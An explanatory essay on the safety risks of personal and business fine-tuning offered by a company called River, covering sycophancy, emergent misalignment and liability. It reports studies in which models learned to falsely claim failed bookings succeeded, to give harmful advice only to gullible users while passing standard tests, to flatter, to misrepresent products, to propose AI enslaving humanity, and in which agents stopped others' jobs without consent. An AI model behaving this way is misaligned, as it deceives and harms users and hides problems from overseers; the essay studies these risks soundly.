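OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and launched the update anyway. Over the next two days, OpenAI monitored usage and saw that something was wrong. It then restored the old version for everyone in about 24 hours.

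A supplier of personal models would find both steps harder. OpenAI could look for a pattern across a huge number of users who had the same model. If one person's model starts flattering them, only that person can notice, and they may like the flattery.

Flattery can also do harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when a user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Participants still tended to rate the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use that AI again. A personal model trained on their approval would have become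 more flattering.

However, people don't always prefer agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three large collections of human ratings that developers use for training. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare two answers, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28 percent of cases and the less agreeable one in 20 percent. In another collection, gathered in five countries to capture diverse values, the gap was only 1.5 points. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

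Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to River's plan, because its raters are real users reacting to their own conversations. When those users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, they preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by a margin of 23 points. In the five-country collection, raters preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often. A supplier can therefore reduce flattery by choosing its raters and instructions carefully, but a personal model has only one rater, who was not chosen for good judgment.

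### Flattery from notes and from instructions

A model can also become too agreeable when a user's preferences are kept as notes instead of trained into its weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta wrote 3,298 messages that invited a model to agree with something it should question, and gave them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points with the profile. Another person's profile had little effect, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase.

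The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, which suggests that developers can largely prevent it. The users were synthetic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested profiles placed in the prompt, and training a profile into the weights could have a larger or smaller effect.

Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately most often with users who seemed closed to disagreement, doing so 34 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for users who seemed open to it. A model that learned from the first group's reactions would probably agree with them even more.

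Babuschkin's own example, "be more casual, like we're friends", may have a related drawback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which showed that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. Casual isn't the same as warm, but someone who asks a model to talk like a friend is asking for both.

River could avoid using approval as a reward by relying on self-distillation, which trains the model to behave as if the user's instruction were in its prompt. This makes the model follow its owner's instructions more closely, so the result depends on whether the owner asks for the right thing. An owner who says "tell me when I'm wrong" could make the model more honest, but one who says "stop criticizing my plan" would get less criticism, including any that would have saved the plan.

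### Training on approval from vulnerable users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, late 2024) tested what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a model on its users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, simulated users talked to the model and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training then made the approved answers more likely. The conversations covered bookings, politics, personal problems and advice on risky decisions.

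In the booking test, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users reacted badly when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In the conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage harmful behavior in users who wanted encouragement. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training.

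The researchers then made only 2 percent of the users in those personal conversations gullible. The model learned to recognize the gullible users and gave them harmful advice, while treating the other 98 percent properly. Its scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity didn't change, so a developer relying on those tests would have seen no problem.

These were old, small models with simulated users, and the researchers concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The 2 percent result still matters for River because a single model serving everyone learned to treat a few users differently. A personal model wouldn't even need to tell users apart. If its owner is gullible, all its feedback will be the kind that rewards bad advice. In a footnote, Williams and colleagues write that they would expect the effects to be worse with a separate adapter for each user. If River had a million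 users and 2 percent were this vulnerable, 20,000 people would have a model that learned to give them bad advice.

The obvious defenses only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety examples did little to make the personal conversations safer, even when those examples made up 75 percent of the training data. The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before each update. In the booking test, this stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

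### Broad misbehavior from narrow training

Training can also go wrong when the customer chooses every example. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws, then asked it about unrelated subjects. They named the result emergent misalignment and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as intended, but also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time. The original model never gave misaligned answers to those questions. Some of the fine-tuned model's answers contained violent advice, and one proposed that AI should enslave humanity.

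The 20 percent figure comes from questions the researchers selected, so it is not an estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. Besides GPT-4o, the effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the family that River uses in its published example.

Control experiments show that flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect didn't appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The model seems to have learned something more general from giving bad code to a user who hadn't asked for it. According to Nature Asia, the researchers suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces that kind of behavior elsewhere, although how it spreads remains unclear.

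Small adapters can produce the effect too. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes training rank-32 adapters on harmful advice about medicine, finance or sports, with 1,100 to 1,250 harmful examples in each field. Models trained on bad medical advice, for instance, gave harmful answers about relationships and politics. Other researchers have triggered emergent misalignment with rank-1 adapters, the smallest possible.

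The insurer has 18,000 old claims for training, so 1,250 bad examples would be 7 percent of them. Ordinary mistakes in the archive are probably not enough to cause broad misbehavior, since a claim sent to the wrong desk looks more like an error than an attempt to hurt someone. Old letters that misled customers about their rights would be more worrying, because they resemble the harmful advice in these experiments. Even these letters might not cause broad misbehavior if they made up only 7 percent of the examples and the rest were good, but the insurer would do better to remove them than to take the risk.

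The insurer can also test for the problem cheaply. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal* (2026) tests for broad misbehavior by asking a model 240 general questions four times each and having another AI model grade every answer for alignment and coherence. At up to 600 tokens per answer, the insurer's model would write at most 576,000 tokens, which would cost 77 cents at Tinker's price for the Qwen model, plus the cost of grading. Even if all 960 answers passed, the true failure rate on such questions could still be about 0.3 percent, or six bad answers a day for a chatbot that talks to 2,000 customers daily.

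### Scores that reward the wrong thing

In reinforcement learning, a customer can cause misbehavior without supplying any bad examples, by rewarding a result and ignoring how the model gets it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two 8-billion-weight models and rank-16 adapters, the same rank as in River's example. In one test, a model wrote competing sales pitches for real products, and 20 simulated customers chose the pitch they preferred. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the winning pitches. They ran similar tests with election messages and social media posts.

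After this training, the Llama model's pitches beat the original model's 56 percent of the time. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.41 percent, and to 2.60 percent when the model was also trained to predict the customers' comments. The Qwen model gained almost nothing in sales, but its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent. The share of its social media posts containing false information rose more, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. These increases occurred even though the models had instructions to be truthful.

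The study is less alarming than its abstract, in which El and Zou mostly give relative increases, such as 188.6 percent more disinformation. They also combine results from two different models by pairing Llama's 4.9 percent gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3 percent increase in disinformation. In one test, false information in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. The results suggest that a score based only on approval or sales often makes a model somewhat less honest. A business could miss an increase of half a percentage point for months, because sales would be rising or flat.

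An AI judge can introduce the same problem through its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rules for 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded a model for avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. The researchers trained a small Llama model with GRPO for 1,000 steps under each set of rules. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent when the rules favored a value and 36.9 percent when they favored its opposite. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and 20 random values had no consistent effect. The insurer should still read the judge's rules before using them to reward tactful refusal letters.

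### Keeping a model's safeguards

One defense is to penalize a model for moving away from its original behavior, by comparing it with the frozen copy described earlier. El and Zou cite work by Kaczér and colleagues, who found that this penalty reduces emergent misalignment but makes the model perform worse. A customer who judges a run only by its accuracy therefore has a reason to weaken the penalty or switch it off. Fireworks' public recipe makes the penalty optional.

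The drawback isn't the same in every project, since a similar penalty helped Bridgewater's custom model beat the best closed model. But Bridgewater's "teacher" changes during training, so while it keeps training stable, it doesn't tie the custom model to the original model's safeguards.

A personal model needs a more selective defense because its owner asked for some of the change. River could let the style change freely and apply the penalty only to a fixed set of safety questions. But Williams and colleagues found that standard safety examples improved their models' test scores without removing the harmful behavior, so the questions would have to resemble the conversations in which the owner's feedback rewards bad answers. Those conversations differ from person to person.

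If prevention fails, a customer can try to retrain the model. The 2026 study with the 240-question test includes a repair experiment, which merges the misaligned adapter into the base model and then trains a new adapter on good examples of the same task. More simply, the insurer can delete the adapter, correct the archive and train again from the untouched base model for a few hundred dollars. For a personal model, deleting the adapter would also discard the good updates.

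### Harm to other people

Suppose the insurer rewards its model for keeping payouts low. The model learns to send honest but expensive claims to the investigators, and some claimants give up. The model knows its owner, understands the goal and acts in the owner's interest, so it meets all the conditions in Babuschkin's definition, which doesn't take the claimants into account.

An AI that serves its owner can harm other people even if the owner isn't selfish. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent that served a whole group with a team of agents that each served one person. The 77 scenarios involved shared resources, such as a clinic's calendar, a computing budget or a group food order. Teams did worse than the single agent in all four environments, even though their agents could exchange messages.

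In the group orders and bookings, one person made a specific request, such as having only a side dish. The single agent honored it about twice as often as the teams. Teams overrode the request at least once in 65 to 77 percent of sessions, depending on the model, for example by adding something the person had declined. When sharing a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per session. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per session, and Opus 5 never did. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against people's.

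Much of this was poor coordination rather than hostility. The message with the request nearly always went out before the order was placed, but in a third to a half of cases the ordering agent hadn't yet seen it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed sessions with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 percent of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46 percent without the rule.

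The study shows that agents can each serve their owners well and still produce a bad result for the group. It doesn't show what River's models would do, because none of these agents had learned from one person over months. The checkout rule was part of the shared ordering system, so its success didn't depend on how any owner had shaped an agent. If millions of people had personal AIs, the companies that run calendars, shops and booking sites would need many such rules.

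### The case for many owners

River's best safety argument is that no single large company should control all of AI and decide what people may do with it, as Babuschkin told General Catalyst. When OpenAI mistakenly made GPT-4o too flattering, the change reached everyone who used that model in ChatGPT within two days. A company that controls a model on that scale could also change it deliberately to favor its own products or political views, but an owner with a copy of the weights could refuse the change.

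The large laboratories' alignment work is imperfect too. In the tests at Meta, the 14 models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent before anyone added a profile. Owners who can choose and change their models don't have to wait for a laboratory to fix a weak one. But the lowest rate shows how good central training can be, and most individuals would struggle to match it.

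Separate ownership protects people less if everyone starts from the same few base models. A flaw in a popular Qwen model, whether accidental or planted, would pass to every custom model built on it. If River's training method encouraged flattery, it would do so for all of River's users, even though each owned a different adapter. With many owners, some will also want a harmful model. A closed laboratory can refuse such a customer or close the account, but nobody can withdraw weights already on the customer's own computer.

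River's plan would also do little about the concentration of power that matters most if Babuschkin's own forecast is right. He told General Catalyst that he could imagine superintelligent AIs that only governments and large corporations can use, with open models for everybody else. Ordinary people would then have more control over their everyday AI, but the most powerful systems would still belong to a few organizations.

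For a business with a narrow task, the case for ownership is much stronger. The insurer can test its model on 2,000 claims with known answers, and the weights stay fixed between training runs, so the model it tested is the one it uses. It can also have a program reject any output except the name of one of the three desks, so a model that would give bad answers about politics can't output them. The model could still send claims to the wrong desk, but the accuracy test measures how often it does. The insurer loses this protection if it later uses the same model to write letters or talk to customers.

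### Who answers for a custom model

Suppose the insurer uses its model for letters, and one of them falsely tells a customer they have no right to appeal. The developer made the base model, River ran the training, and the insurer chose the examples and the scoring. The customer will complain to the insurer, which sent the letter and can't blame the error on software it had trained. Whether the insurer can recover anything from River or the developer depends on its contracts and the law where it operates.

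The adapter makes it easier to find the technical cause. The insurer can have the model write the same letter 100 times with the adapter on and 100 times with it off. If the false statement appears in 30 letters with the adapter and two without, the training caused most of the problem. If the insurer has downloaded the adapter, it can repeat the test in another inference program. A rate of 30 percent on River's service and 2 percent elsewhere would point to River's software. The insurer can trace the fault further only if it has kept the checkpoint, the training data and the scoring program.

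Sometimes no single party is at fault. Good developers give a base model safeguards, the insurer may weaken them without noticing, and River sees neither the insurer's test results nor its letters. Each could reasonably have expected one of the others to check.

Contracts tend to put responsibility on the customer. Thinking Machines, for example, makes its customers responsible for their datasets, including whether the data is "appropriate and sufficient" for their purposes and lawful to use. River's terms will probably be similar. It is reasonable to hold the insurer responsible for its choice of data, which it can judge better than River can, but less reasonable to hold it responsible for faults in the training method, which it can't inspect.

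River doesn't appear to have published a usage policy for its API, how it screens customers or training data, or any safety tests of models trained through the service. The license agreement for marketplace buyers may contain rules on use, and River may carry out checks that it hasn't made public. On its hosted service, River could scan training data for harmful examples and run a general test on each finished adapter for about a dollar. It has much less opportunity to do either when a customer runs its software on-premises.

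The customer for a personal AI would be someone who only asked for a more casual tone. That person can't review the training data their own conversations produced, and wouldn't know if an update had weakened a safeguard. River would choose the base model, the learning method, the tests and when to update. The owner would hold the weights, but River would have made nearly all the decisions that determine whether they are safe, so River should carry most of the responsibility.
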